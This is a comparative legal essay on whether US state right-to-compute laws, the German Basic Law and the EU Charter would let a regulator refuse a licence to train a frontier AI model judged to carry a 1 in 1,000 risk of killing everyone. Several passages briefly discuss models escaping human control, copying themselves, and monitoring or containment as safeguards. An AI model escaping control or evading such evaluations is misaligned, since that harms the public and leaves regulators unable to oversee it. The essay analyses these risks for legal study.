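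The Ohio General Assembly's original bill counted "preventing and remediating" public nuisances from data centres as a compelling interest, but a committee removed "preventing" in June 2026. That could matter for a danger like the one in the licence case, where nobody would be left to remedy the harm. Ohio's list of compelling interests also lacks Montana's phrase "not limited to", so a company might argue that the list is complete, though judges usually treat "including" as introducing examples.

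The bill has made slow progress. The Ohio House of Representatives lists five committee hearings on *House Bill 392* between October 2025 and June 2026. The only witness listed as an opponent came from the Alliance for the Great Lakes, and the Mackinac Center reports that the opposing testimony was about data centres' use of water. According to the Ohio House, the full chamber had not passed the bill by August. No Senate committee had taken it up by late November, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the two-year session ends in December.

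New Hampshire's bill came closer to becoming law. According to the General Court's record, a House committee supported it 15–0 and the House passed it in March 2026. Cornerstone's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) counts 96 public submissions against the bill and 11 in favour. In May the Senate sent the bill to "interim study", which shelved it.

Idaho legislators let a similar measure die in committee, as Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* reports. The Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* lists bills in South Carolina and Virginia, neither of which appears to have become law.

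### Why supporters want these laws

Montana's governor, Greg Gianforte, defended the act by saying it protected people's right to compute and innovate "on their own property without unnecessary interference", as Griffin reports in *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act*.

Jake Morabito of ALEC testified in New Hampshire that the government should have to justify a rule before it takes effect and should concentrate on "tangible, proven threats" (Morabito, 2026, *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute*). He said state legislators had filed more than 2,000 bills on AI and automation since 2022, and that small businesses could struggle with the cost of complying. He denied that the bill was a "blank check" for people who cause harm.

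Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for lighter regulation of technology, make the fullest case for a right to compute. They say a state would infringe this right if it made a start-up get approval merely because its product used advanced AI, or told a family that its home server was too powerful to run without permission. They also criticise California's SB 1047, a bill that would have set safety rules for the largest models, because it regulated AI by scale and computing power instead of demonstrated harm. In their view, the law should punish harmful conduct such as fraud, whether or not it involves a computer, and not restrict the tools.

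That rule is sensible for a laptop but less helpful in the licence case, because training a model is also conduct, and the regulator objects to a particular training run rather than to the chips.

Barkley and Chinault also appeal to an American tradition of experimenting with new tools without first asking the government for permission. That tradition covered printing presses and personal computers, but Americans have long needed permission for other things, such as blasting rock with gunpowder. Advanced AI might belong in either group, even if it is classed as computing.

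Barkley makes a better argument in his article for the James Madison Institute, that new laws may reasonably spell out how old rights apply to new technology. The First Amendment protects speech online even though it was written long before the internet. But an old right should keep its old limits when it is applied to new technology, and American property owners have never had a general right to endanger their neighbours.

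### What an ordinary statute can protect

A legislature can't change a constitution by passing an ordinary statute. Montana's judges decide what its constitution means, and they may disagree with the legislators who found a right to compute in it. One legislature also can't stop a later one from repealing or overriding its laws. If Montana passed an AI licensing law in 2027, legislators could repeal the Right to Compute Act in the same bill or declare that the licensing requirement met the Act's standards. Even if they did neither, judges would normally let a later, more specific law override an earlier, more general one.

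In Hohfeld's terms, the company would have an immunity against officials and city councils, but not against the legislature. Ohio's sponsors admit this by exempting the legislature from their bill. Montana's definition of government includes "any branch" of the state, but legislators can't make an ordinary statute permanent by saying it binds them.

The act is therefore likely to affect mainly agencies and local governments. Griffin welcomes it as protection from "excessive local ordinances". The Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes such limits on local power, counts bills like it among attempts to stop cities from regulating AI. A town could still use the act's exception for nuisances to restrict a noisy data centre, but it would have more trouble banning one just because residents disliked AI.

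The act could still help a developer. Suppose a later licensing law let a regulator refuse any licence "in the public interest" and did not mention the right to compute. A court might read the two laws together and require the regulator to justify each refusal under the act's stricter test. Legislators might also be embarrassed to repeal a right they had called fundamental. But a developer who wanted lasting protection would need a constitutional amendment. New Hampshire legislators proposed one, CACR 6, but the House rejected it.

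None of these state laws could protect a developer from an act of Congress. Montana's act expressly leaves federal law unaffected, so a federal regulator could refuse a licence without meeting Montana's test.

### Which purposes are lawful?

The right covers only computing "for lawful purposes". If a state makes it a crime to train large models without a licence, a prosecutor could argue that the act doesn't protect unlicensed training because it is no longer lawful. On that reading, the government could avoid the act's test by banning whatever it wanted to restrict.

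A judge would probably avoid that reading because it would give the act almost no effect. A more sensible test is whether the purpose would be lawful without the restriction being challenged. The company would pass because designing medicines is lawful, while a gang that used the same chips to steal from bank accounts would fail because theft would still be illegal.

Even then, the company might face charges under older criminal law. Montana makes it a crime to knowingly engage in conduct that creates a substantial risk of death to another person. A prosecutor could argue that the company knew about the risk because it had read the evaluators' report. The company would reply that a 1 in 1,000 risk isn't substantial. If a court disagreed, the training would be unlawful whatever the company planned to do with the model, and the right to compute would probably not protect it.

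### The licence case in Montana

No court is known to have applied Montana's act, so any prediction of a ruling is partly a guess. Suppose the company's data centre is in Montana, and a later statute requires a licence but does not exempt the regulator from the act. Refusing the licence is clearly a government action, and preventing everyone's death is clearly a compelling interest. The parties would dispute whether the refusal was demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored.

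The act requires the state to show that its restriction is necessary, which is different from showing that the harm has already happened. A city can show that a theatre needs a fire exit even if the theatre has never burned down. This gives the state an answer if the company argues, as Morabito does, that the state may act only against proven threats, and that no model has ever caused human extinction.

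The regulator would still need more than the number 1 in 1,000. A judge would probably want evidence on these points:

- how the evaluators reached their estimate, how far wrong it could be, and whether other competent people agree
- whether the refusal would lower the risk, or the company would simply rent chips in Wyoming and train the same model there
- how much danger would remain if the regulator allowed the training with closer monitoring, stronger containment or pauses for testing

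The possible move to Wyoming is a problem for any single state, since a model trained there could kill Montanans just as easily. Montana could answer that moving a large training run takes time and money, and that courts don't usually require a state to solve a whole problem before addressing part of it. But if the company already had a contract for the same chips in Wyoming, Montana would find it much harder to show that the refusal was necessary.

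The company's best argument could be that the regulator had a less restrictive option. Suppose closer monitoring would cut the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The company would say that the regulator should have granted the licence on that condition, and the regulator would reply that the expected toll would still be 82,000 deaths. American courts usually ask whether the alternative would serve the government's purpose as well as the restriction does. Monitoring fails that test because it leaves some risk that a refusal avoids. But applied strictly, the test would let the regulator refuse any model with any risk at all, so a judge would have to decide how much risk is acceptable without a figure from the act.

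The regulator should win the licence case because its evidence is strong and its refusal is narrow. But it might lose and have to decide again if it never considered safeguards that would have removed nearly all the danger.

A ban on every training run above a set computing threshold would be harder to defend, since it would stop safe models along with dangerous ones. A legislature could reduce this problem by using the threshold only to decide which models need an evaluation, and refusing a licence only if the evaluation found a serious danger.

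The company might object even to the evaluation, because the act counts a required "test" as a government action when it restricts how people use their computers. The state would then have to justify the evaluation before knowing the results. A judge would probably uphold a short test for a very large model, since it is a small burden compared with a ban and the state has no other reliable way to learn about the danger. But if judges demanded proof that a particular model was dangerous before anyone could examine it, a developer could protect itself by not checking whether its model was dangerous.

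## Occupational freedom and the social obligation of property in Germany

German judges demand better reasons for restricting a business than American federal courts do. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, protects work and property, and the Federal Constitutional Court tests limits on either for proportionality. A law passes if it has a legitimate aim, can help achieve it, restricts people no more than an equally effective alternative would, and does not burden them too heavily for what it achieves. Companies based in Germany have these rights too, so an American developer could probably sue through a German subsidiary.

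### The Pharmacy judgment

Article 12 of the Basic Law lets people choose their occupation freely and lets the legislature regulate how they practise it. In the 1950s, Bavaria allowed a new pharmacy only if the public needed one and neighbouring pharmacies could financially withstand the competition. Officials refused to let a qualified pharmacist open a shop in Traunreut, and he challenged the refusal in the Federal Constitutional Court. He won in the *Apotheken-decision* (1958), usually called the Pharmacy judgment in English. According to the headnotes reproduced by juraexamen.info, a German website for law students, the court concluded that, for the time being, pharmacy law could not contain objective limits on who may open a shop.

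The judges treated choosing and practising an occupation as one freedom, because someone who opens a pharmacy does both at once. They let the state regulate both, but the more a rule interferes with the choice, the stronger the state's reason must be. This produced a three-step scale.

| Kind of rule | What the state must show | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| A rule on how people practise a trade | Sensible reasons of the common good, and a burden that isn't excessive | A duty to report large training runs |
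| A personal condition of entry, such as an exam | An important public interest, and a condition in proportion to the work | A requirement to employ qualified safety and security staff |
| An objective limit on entry, which applicants cannot influence | A provable or highly probable serious danger to a paramount public interest | A cap on the number of companies that may train the largest models |

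The Federal Constitutional Court judged objective limits most strictly because they can shut out people who have met every legal requirement. It also suspected that such limits often protect established businesses from competition, a purpose it said could never justify them. A legislature has to start with the mildest kind of rule and may move to a harsher one only if the milder kind would very probably fail to deal with the danger.

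A duty to report training runs should easily pass the proportionality test. A competence requirement should also pass if it matches the work, since developers know about it in advance and can hire the people they need. Requiring a doctorate in physics from everyone who runs a data centre would be disproportionate.

A ban on certain training runs is harder to classify. A company that may not train one model can usually train others, so the ban looks like a rule about how it does business. But German judges define an occupation broadly enough to include new kinds of work, and a start-up founded only to train very large models could argue that the ban had closed its occupation altogether. The refusal in the licence case seems closer to a rule of practice, though a severe one, because the company could change the result by making its model safer, whereas the pharmacist could do nothing about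 how many pharmacies Traunreut already had.

If a court disagreed and applied the test for objective limits, the company would have a good argument, because a 1 in 1,000 chance is nowhere near "highly probable". The regulator would answer that the state must prove a serious danger, which German law distinguishes from the harm itself. As Marburger (1981) explains, danger in technical safety law depends on both the likelihood and the extent of harm, so in exceptional cases even a remote possibility is enough. The evaluators have shown a danger, although the harm will probably never happen. The judges of 1958 were thinking about medicine shortages, not extinction, but the regulator's interpretation is better, because otherwise the test would give the least protection against the rarest and worst disasters.

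### Property that entails obligations

Article 14 of the Basic Law guarantees property but leaves its "content and limits" to the legislature. Under its second paragraph, property entails obligations, and its use should also serve the public good. The third allows expropriation only for the public good and only under a law that provides for compensation. Limits on harmful use are part of property itself under the Basic Law, as they are in Honoré's account of ownership.

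The legislature decides what property is, but it cannot simply define away inconvenient rights, because the constitutional court requires a fair balance between the owner's freedom and the public good. The court also protects some property much more strongly than other property, a distinction it set out in the Co-determination judgment of 1979.

That case concerned a 1976 statute that gave employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers, though the shareholders' side kept a casting vote. Companies and employers' associations complained that the statute took away control of what the shareholders owned, and the court rejected their complaint. It held that protection is strongest where property secures personal freedom, as a home does, and weakens as the owner's decisions affect more non-owners. Shareholders in a large company make decisions about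 other people's working lives.

On this scale, a student's laptop gets strong protection and a data centre for training frontier models gets much less. People can be affected by property without depending on it, and in cases about nuclear power the court has also counted the danger to outsiders. This counts against the company if it argues that the woman who objects to her 0.1% chance of death doesn't depend on it, whereas employees depend on their employer for a living.

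### Kalkar and the risk that everyone must bear

Nuclear reactors are the closest German precedent for the licence case, because they are privately owned machines with a small chance of causing an enormous disaster. In 1972, officials gave the first partial permit for a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses, at Kalkar near the Dutch border. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. A regional court worried about the large-scale use of plutonium and asked the constitutional court whether parliament had left too much for officials to decide.

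In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court held that only parliament could decide whether Germany should use nuclear energy, because the decision affected citizens' freedom and living conditions so deeply. Parliament had done so in the Atomic Energy Act, which allowed a licence only if the applicant took every precaution necessary in the light of existing science and technology. The farmer's side thought this standard too vague, but the judges thought a general standard protected people better than rigid rules, which would soon be out of date. They added that parliament might have to reconsider its decision if unexpected developments called it into question.

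The Federal Constitutional Court also had to decide how safe a reactor must be. It accepted that officials may license a plant even when nobody can rule out an accident with certainty. The remaining chance of an accident, called residual risk, must be as low as possible, and the worse the possible harm, the lower it must be. This is much like the sliding scale that Nozick considered. The judges reasoned that requiring certainty would forbid almost every technology. They held that once an accident is practically excluded, all citizens must bear the remaining uncertainty. The legal scholar Rybski describes this idea as controversial but notes that the court has applied it consistently.

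The company in the licence case probably can't justify the woman's 0.1% chance of death as a residual risk. The judges held that if science demands a precaution that engineers can't yet provide, officials must refuse the licence. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone is not practically excluded, even if the company has done its best. Citizens have to bear the residual risk of a reactor because parliament, acting for them, decided to allow reactors, not because somebody owns one.

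The Kalkar reactor never went into operation, and the site is now an amusement park.

### Closing the reactors

In 2002, parliament decided to end nuclear power. It limited how much more electricity each plant could produce, based on a working life of 32 years, but fixed no closing dates. In December 2010, under a later government, parliament gave the plants an average of 12 more years. The following March, a tsunami caused three reactors at Fukushima in Japan to melt down. By August 2011, parliament had cancelled the extra years, fixed a closing date for every plant and ended electricity production at eight of them. E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall complained that this was expropriation.

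In the *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the reactor owners' claim that they had been expropriated. It held that the state expropriates something only if it acquires the thing for itself or for somebody else. The companies still owned the reactors, and a limit on use isn't an expropriation even if it makes the property almost worthless. American takings law, by contrast, can treat a severe enough regulation as a taking. The court also held that an operating licence isn't property, because it is a permission from the state that the holder hasn't earned through its own efforts and can't dispose of as an owner could.

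The closures therefore limited property rights, and the judges asked whether those limits were proportionate. The court gave parliament unusually wide discretion because a reactor does little for anyone's personal freedom and carries extreme risks for the public.

The companies' best argument was that Fukushima had revealed nothing new about German reactors. Parliament had considered the same risk acceptable only months earlier. The Federal Constitutional Court largely accepted this account of the facts but upheld the change of policy. It thought that deciding whether to accept the risk of an extremely unlikely but extremely destructive accident is partly political, so parliament may respond when the public becomes less willing to accept it. But the judges also held that a serious interference with rights must rest on dangers that people can realistically recognise, and that a change in public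 opinion will often not be enough to justify a sudden reversal that destroys protected investments.

### Who was owed money

Parliament owed no compensation for cancelling the 12 extra years, although they allowed almost twice as much electricity as the plants had left from their 2002 allowances. It had granted those years for reasons of energy policy, the companies had done nothing to earn them, and eight months was too short to build a business around them.

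But the Federal Constitutional Court found two violations of Article 14. The first was that Vattenfall and RWE could no longer use up their 2002 electricity allowances before the closing dates, and each stood to lose about four years of a reactor's output. Parliament had granted those allowances to compensate for ending a right to operate without a time limit, so it needed an especially strong reason to take them away. Two competitors, E.ON and EnBW, could use all of theirs, and nobody offered a good reason for the difference. Letting Vattenfall and RWE produce the missing electricity would also have added little risk, since it amounted to about eight and a half years of one reactor's output, compared with roughly 262 years for all the allowances granted in 2002.

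The other violation concerned investments that operators had made in their plants because of the extension. Parliament had encouraged these investments and then made them worthless. Operators could claim compensation for those made between October 28, 2010, when parliament voted for the extra years, and March 16, 2011, when the environment ministry announced a moratorium.

The judges let parliament choose how to correct the violations. It could let some plants run longer, make unused allowances easier to sell, or pay compensation, which didn't have to cover the full loss. Parliament passed an amendment in 2018 that never took effect, and in 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament still hadn't corrected the violations.

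In March 2021, the government agreed to pay about €2.43 billion, of which Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. According to DW's *German utilities win nuclear dispute*, the operators had estimated their losses at about €19 billion, roughly eight times what they received.

### How far AI resembles nuclear power

A frontier model resembles a reactor in some respects, since it might do a great deal of good but has a small chance of doing enormous harm to people who have no say in how its owner runs it. A general safety standard would also suit AI, because developers change their methods every year.

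The 2016 judgment helps answer the objection, which Montana would also face, that the company could train the same model elsewhere. Reactors just across the border still posed some danger to Germany, but the Federal Constitutional Court thought reducing the risk at home was enough to justify the closures. This reasoning is weaker for AI, because closing a reactor largely removes its danger, while moving a training run abroad doesn't make Germans any safer.

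The comparison is weakest in estimating the risk. Nuclear engineers understand fission well and have long records of how often pumps, valves and operators fail, so they can divide a possible accident into smaller failures and estimate how likely each one is. Nobody has a similar record for a model that might escape human control, and the disaster could come from the model's own behaviour without any part failing. The evaluators' estimate of 1 in 1,000 would therefore be much harder to defend in a real German court than an estimate for a reactor.

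Estimates of nuclear risk have failed too. Alexander (1997), in *Die Reaktorkatastrophe von Tschernobyl*, recalls that before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, safety studies classed such an accident as "hypothetical", meaning that analysts did not think it could really happen. The studies had good records of ordinary failures but still left out the accident that mattered most. An AI risk estimate could have the same gap, and the true risk would then be higher than the figure the regulator saw.

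When a risk is too uncertain to estimate, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Under the Atomic Energy Act, an applicant must show that it has taken the precautions science requires, and a developer can't do this if nobody knows which precautions would work. But when parliament takes away something it has already allowed, the 2016 judgment requires a danger that people can realistically recognise. Uncertainty therefore counts mostly against companies starting something new and gives more protection to those already operating lawfully.

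### The state's duty to protect life

Article 2(2) of Germany's Basic Law gives everyone a right to life and physical integrity. Since an abortion case in 1975, the constitutional court has held that this right forbids the state to kill people and also obliges it to protect them from one another. American constitutional law recognises no general duty of this kind, so an American regulator usually has the power to protect people but no constitutional obligation to use it.

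In the Kalkar case, the Federal Constitutional Court said that every branch of the state must try to recognise possible dangers in time and counter them by constitutional means. In another reactor case the following year, it held that a state that licenses a dangerous plant shares responsibility for the danger. In its 2016 judgment, the court counted the protection of life and health in favour of the closures, along with the state's separate duty under Article 20a to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations.

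It is less clear that the woman could force the regulator to refuse the licence. German judges leave legislatures wide discretion over how to protect people and intervene mainly when the protection is plainly inadequate. In 2010, they rejected a complaint from a German woman who feared that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. They said she had to show at least a conceivable way the experiments could cause such a disaster, however great it would be. The woman in the licence case has a report from competent evaluators, so she would have a much stronger claim. If the regulator read that report and granted the licence anyway, she could argue that the state had not protected her at all.

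### The licence case under the Basic Law

No German court is known to have ruled on a refusal to let a company train an AI model, so the likely outcome has to be inferred from cases about pharmacies, company boards and nuclear reactors. Much depends on whether parliament has passed a law requiring a licence, because under the Kalkar decision a regulator can't impose that requirement merely because it is worried. Germany appears to have no such law for training a model, and without one the company should win.

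If a statute authorizes the refusal, the company should lose. The refusal protects life, and it limits the company's property rather than expropriating it, because nobody acquires the chips. As in Montana, the company could argue for closer monitoring instead only if monitoring would work as well as a refusal. Article 12 probably adds little, because the Federal Constitutional Court found in 2016 that occupational freedom protected the power companies no further than their property rights did. The company could still argue that a refusal is too great a burden if it just reduces a small risk to a tiny one. That would be a serious argument if the risk were a 1 in 10 million chance of a local accident, but it is a poor one when the risk is a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone.

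The company would probably get no compensation, since it never had permission to train the model and can use its chips for other work. If parliament had first licensed such training and encouraged companies to build for it, then reversed its decision a few months later, the company could, like the reactor operators, seek compensation for some of the money it had spent in the meantime, but it still couldn't insist on training the model.

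## Freedom to conduct a business under Article 16 of the EU Charter

A company in Germany can also invoke the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights to challenge an EU statute on AI. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law. It became binding in 2009 and was the first major international human-rights document to protect the running of a business. Article 16 recognises "the freedom to conduct a business", but only "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices".

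Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business "in accordance with Union law and national laws and ...". Read literally, that phrase would let any law override the freedom. When politicians and officials drafted the Charter in 2000, centre-right members wanted free enterprise to have its own article, separate from the right to choose an occupation. A German member asked why entrepreneurs deserved special treatment, and an Italian member pointed out that no European constitution protected business unconditionally. The drafters added this qualification as a late compromise on September 26, the day they settled the text.

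Judges at the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, require a justification for any law that restricts business, as they do for laws that restrict other rights. They have not read the phrase literally, but they cite its unusual wording as a reason to accept many kinds of restriction.

### From a coal merchant to a fundamental right

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 16* reproduces the official Explanations to the Charter, which trace the freedom to conduct a business to a 1974 case, *Nold*. Nold was a German coal wholesaler that lost its direct supply when new trading rules limited direct supply to dealers who bought large quantities. It argued that the rules violated its property rights and its freedom to do business, but the Court of Justice ruled against it. The court said that such rights were not "unfettered prerogatives" and that judges must consider them in light of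 their social function. It also refused to protect mere commercial opportunities, because uncertainty is part of doing business.

*Nold* is an odd foundation for Article 16, since the judges discussed the right to practise a trade and never mentioned a separate freedom to conduct a business. The limits the judgment placed on economic rights have lasted better than the protection it gave them. Under those limits, a developer can't claim a fundamental right to the profits it hoped to make from a model.

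According to the Explanations, Article 16 has three parts:

- The freedom to exercise an economic activity covers training models and selling access to them.
- Freedom of contract covers a developer's agreements with its engineers, customers and cloud provider. Transformative Private Law points out that the text of Article 16 doesn't mention it, and quotes an adviser to the court who called freedom of contract "the elephant in the room".
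- Free competition would matter most to a small developer if a licensing law favoured its larger rivals.

The closest EU law comes to the argument from ownership is *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), a judgment of the EU General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice. It says that a business may freely use the economic, technical and financial resources available to it, "within the limits of its liability for its own acts". This right covers rented chips as well as owned ones. The liability limit supports the woman's objection to her 0.1% chance of death, because no company could meet its liability for killing everyone.

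### How property differs from business freedom

Article 17 of the Charter separately protects people's right to own and use what they have lawfully acquired. The state may take property only in the public interest and for fair compensation, but the law may regulate its use as far as the general interest requires. As under the Basic Law, refusing the licence would only regulate how the company uses its chips.

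A dispute over football broadcasts shows that the two articles can apply differently. The television company Sky had bought exclusive Austrian rights to Europa League matches. ORF, the public broadcaster, had agreed to pay €700 a minute to show short clips in its news programmes. An EU directive then limited Sky's charge to the extra cost of giving ORF access to the signal, and the Austrian regulator put that cost at zero.

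Sky couldn't rely on its property rights. The IPKat's *The low cost of balancing broadcasting* (2013) explains that when Sky signed its contract in August 2009, EU law already provided for the clips and limited what Sky could charge, so Sky had never acquired a right to charge more. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Events of high interest exclusive broadcasting rights and freedom of information* (2013) calls this a "logical inversion", because the restriction Sky was challenging was used to prove that it had no property to protect. This criticism seems fair, because if the reasoning applied to everything people buy, a legislature could avoid Article 17 by passing its restrictions before anyone made a purchase.

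Sky could still rely on Article 16 because the directive plainly interfered with its business, but it lost on that point too. In *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that legislators could put the public's access to information above freedom of contract. *The freedom to conduct a business and the right to receive information for free* notes a remarkable difference from decisions by the Austrian and German constitutional courts. In 1998 the German court had held that requiring organisers of professional events to give such access for free violated occupational freedom. A developer might therefore get more protection from Germany's Basic Law than from the Charter.

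### When the freedom has prevailed

Businesses have won some important cases under Article 16. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), a Belgian court had ordered an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for illegally shared music, permanently and at its own expense. The Court of Justice held that such an order seriously infringed the provider's freedom to conduct its business. If a legislature required all AI developers to install a costly permanent filter to protect record companies, the developers could cite this case.

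In *Alemo-Herron* (2013), a private company had taken over a London council's leisure services. The transferred employees' contracts tied their pay to agreements between unions and local authorities, and the company could not take part in those negotiations. The Court of Justice held that binding the company to future agreements could damage the very essence of its freedom to conduct a business. Many labour lawyers were appalled, because the relevant directive expressly let governments give workers extra protection. The legal scholar Stephen Weatherill called the judgment "downright odd" and suggested discarding it.

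In *AGET Iraklis* (2016), a Greek cement producer wanted to close a plant and dismiss more than 200 people, but Greek law let the labour minister refuse permission. The Court of Justice accepted that a government may require approval for mass redundancies. It objected to the grounds for refusal, which included the interests of the national economy and conditions in the labour market, because they were so general that an employer couldn't tell when the minister might use them. An AI licensing law that let officials refuse a licence "in the public interest" would have the same fault, but one that let them refuse when an evaluation found a serious danger to life would be much less open to challenge.

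None of these measures protected people from death, and all three came from national law or a national court. The Court of Justice has been less strict with the EU's own legislation, especially legislation that protects consumers. For example, after a volcanic eruption grounded flights across Europe in 2010, Ryanair had to pay for the care of a passenger stranded for a week, although it had done nothing to cause the delay.

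### Precaution and electronic cigarettes

The closest precedent for restricting AI under scientific uncertainty is *Pillbox 38 (UK) Ltd v The Secretary of State for Health*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2016. Pillbox sold electronic cigarettes under the name Totally Wicked. A 2014 EU directive limited the strength of the nicotine liquid and the size of refill bottles, banned most advertising, and required manufacturers to notify the authorities six months before selling a new product.

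Pillbox argued that its products were largely harmless and might help smokers quit. Governments replied that the products might addict people who had never smoked. The World Health Organization reported that there wasn't enough evidence to settle either question. Pillbox conceded that the vapour contained some toxic and carcinogenic substances and that scientists needed to do more research.

The judges upheld the directive under the precautionary principle, which lets legislators act on an uncertain health risk before they know how real or serious it is. They treated the product's novelty as a reason to monitor it more closely than tobacco, which the authorities already knew far more about. Adam Thierer would wait for a concrete, near-term threat before restricting a new technology, but EU law doesn't require legislators to wait.

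Much of this applies to AI, which is also new, possibly very beneficial and fiercely disputed among experts. But everyone in the Pillbox case agreed that nicotine was toxic, whereas nobody has seen an AI model cause a catastrophe on the scale at issue in the licence case. In a 2002 case about antibiotics in animal feed, EU judges said that precautionary measures can't rest on a purely hypothetical risk. The evaluators' report in the licence case should meet that test.

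The Pillbox directive was fairly mild. The judges stressed that manufacturers could still make and sell e-cigarettes and only had to notify the authorities, not get their approval, which would have been a much heavier burden. So the case strongly supports a duty to report a new AI model, but gives weaker support to a power to refuse it. The size of the danger strengthens the case for that power, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone can justify a heavier burden than a possible increase in nicotine addiction.

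### What the AI Act requires

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it acknowledged that the law would restrict the freedom to conduct a business. It argued that the restrictions were proportionate and limited to the minimum needed to prevent serious safety risks and likely violations of other rights. It had considered mandatory rules for every AI system but chose to regulate only the riskier ones.

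The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. This suits software that screens job applicants but not a general-purpose model, which people can use for almost anything. By the time the act became law in 2024, legislators had added separate duties for companies that provide such models.

Since August 2025, these companies have had to document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their providers must notify the Commission, test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act's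 preamble mentions loss of human control and models that copy themselves among the possible risks.

In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Amazon's case suggests that these duties would survive a challenge under Article 16. Amazon objected to the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, pay for independent audits and share data with researchers. The EU General Court agreed that such costly obligations interfere with the freedom to conduct a business, but found them justified and ruled against Amazon. Amazon had argued that an online shop isn't part of a "system" in the way a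 bank is. The judges answered that the law addresses risks to society as a whole, and the AI Act uses "systemic risk" in much the same way. According to European Newsroom, Amazon said it intended to appeal, so the Court of Justice may make the final decision.

### Keeping a model off the market

Suppose the company has trained its model and the Commission refuses to let it onto the European market. Article 52(1) of the Charter sets four conditions for restricting a right:

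1. The restriction must have a basis in law. The AI Act lets the Commission restrict a model's availability, though after *AGET Iraklis* the company could complain if it had no way of knowing what would lead to a refusal.
2. It must respect the essence of the freedom. The company can still sell other models, and perhaps this one once it is safer.
3. It must serve a general interest or protect other people's rights. The refusal does both, since the Charter also contains a right to life.
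4. It must be proportionate, as in German law.

Under the fourth condition, legislators must in principle choose the least burdensome of several suitable measures. But when they make complex political or scientific choices, EU judges strike down a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". The General Court told Amazon that the mere existence of a milder alternative isn't enough to prove a violation. This standard comes close to American rational-basis review, although the judges in the Pillbox case did look at the evidence the legislators had.

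As in the United States, the company would have a better chance challenging the refusal than the statute, because EU judges check whether an official's evidence is accurate, is reliable and supports the decision. The company would probably still lose on the evidence in the licence case.

However, such a refusal might come too late. The AI Act doesn't generally cover research and development before a model reaches the market, and it requires no licence for training. A company could train the model, keep it inside its own data centre and never offer it for sale. A power to keep the model off the market wouldn't prevent a danger that arises during training.

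### Forbidding the training

A regulator would need a new law to stop the training itself. A law allowing officials to forbid one dangerous training run would probably survive a challenge under Article 16 for the same reasons as a refusal to let the model onto the market. Forbidding the run would interfere more with the company's use of its own resources, but the company could still use its chips for other work.

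The outcome of a challenge to a general ban on training models above a certain size is harder to predict. In the Pillbox and Amazon cases, the judges pointed out that the companies could continue their business, but a start-up founded only to train very large models could not do so under such a ban. However, the EU has banned the sale of snus, a moist tobacco that people place under the lip, everywhere except Sweden. In 2004 the Court of Justice upheld that ban against a manufacturer's challenge and added that nobody has a property right in a share of the market. If a producer of snus can lose nearly the whole EU market because its product is addictive and may cause cancer, a developer can hardly claim an absolute right to build something that might kill everyone.

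The ban would be easier to defend if legislators had to review it as the science improved, because precaution justifies acting under uncertainty only while the uncertainty lasts. It would also be easier to defend as an EU law than as a national one, because a single country's ban could obstruct trade within the EU, and judges usually examine such national measures more closely than the EU's own legislation.

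### Too weak or too strong?

Some lawyers want Article 16 to play a larger role. *The freedom to conduct a business in the EU* argues that it could help to integrate Europe's economies and societies and also protect consumers. Others deny that it is a lesser right than others in the Charter, and say that respecting it protects innovation that benefits everyone. They have a point about the test courts apply, because judges who uphold any restriction that isn't manifestly inappropriate may let a legislature impose pointless costs on a small AI developer.

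Other lawyers think the freedom is already too strong. Giubboni, in *Freedom to conduct a business and EU labour law*, criticises what he sees as a neoliberal understanding of free enterprise in the Court of Justice's labour cases. Once judges treat every rule that affects a business as an interference with a fundamental right, the government has to defend rules that workers once took for granted. Courts uphold most restrictions, but a company with good lawyers can delay them, and officials may weaken a rule to avoid a lawsuit. This is a reasonable worry about AI too, since the largest developers can spend more on lawyers than almost anyone else.

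The critics of *Alemo-Herron* have the stronger argument about labour law, where the Court of Justice gave an employer's freedom of contract more weight than the directive did. They are less persuasive when lives are at stake, because no business that won under Article 16 had claimed a right to endanger the public.

*Freedom to Conduct Business in EU Law* asks whether Article 16 should protect freedom from interference or freedom from domination (being subject to someone else's unchecked power). In the licence case, the regulator restricts the company's freedom on the first reading and has to justify doing so. On the second, a company that could decide by itself whether to risk everyone's life would threaten freedom, and a regulator bound by clear rules would help to protect it.
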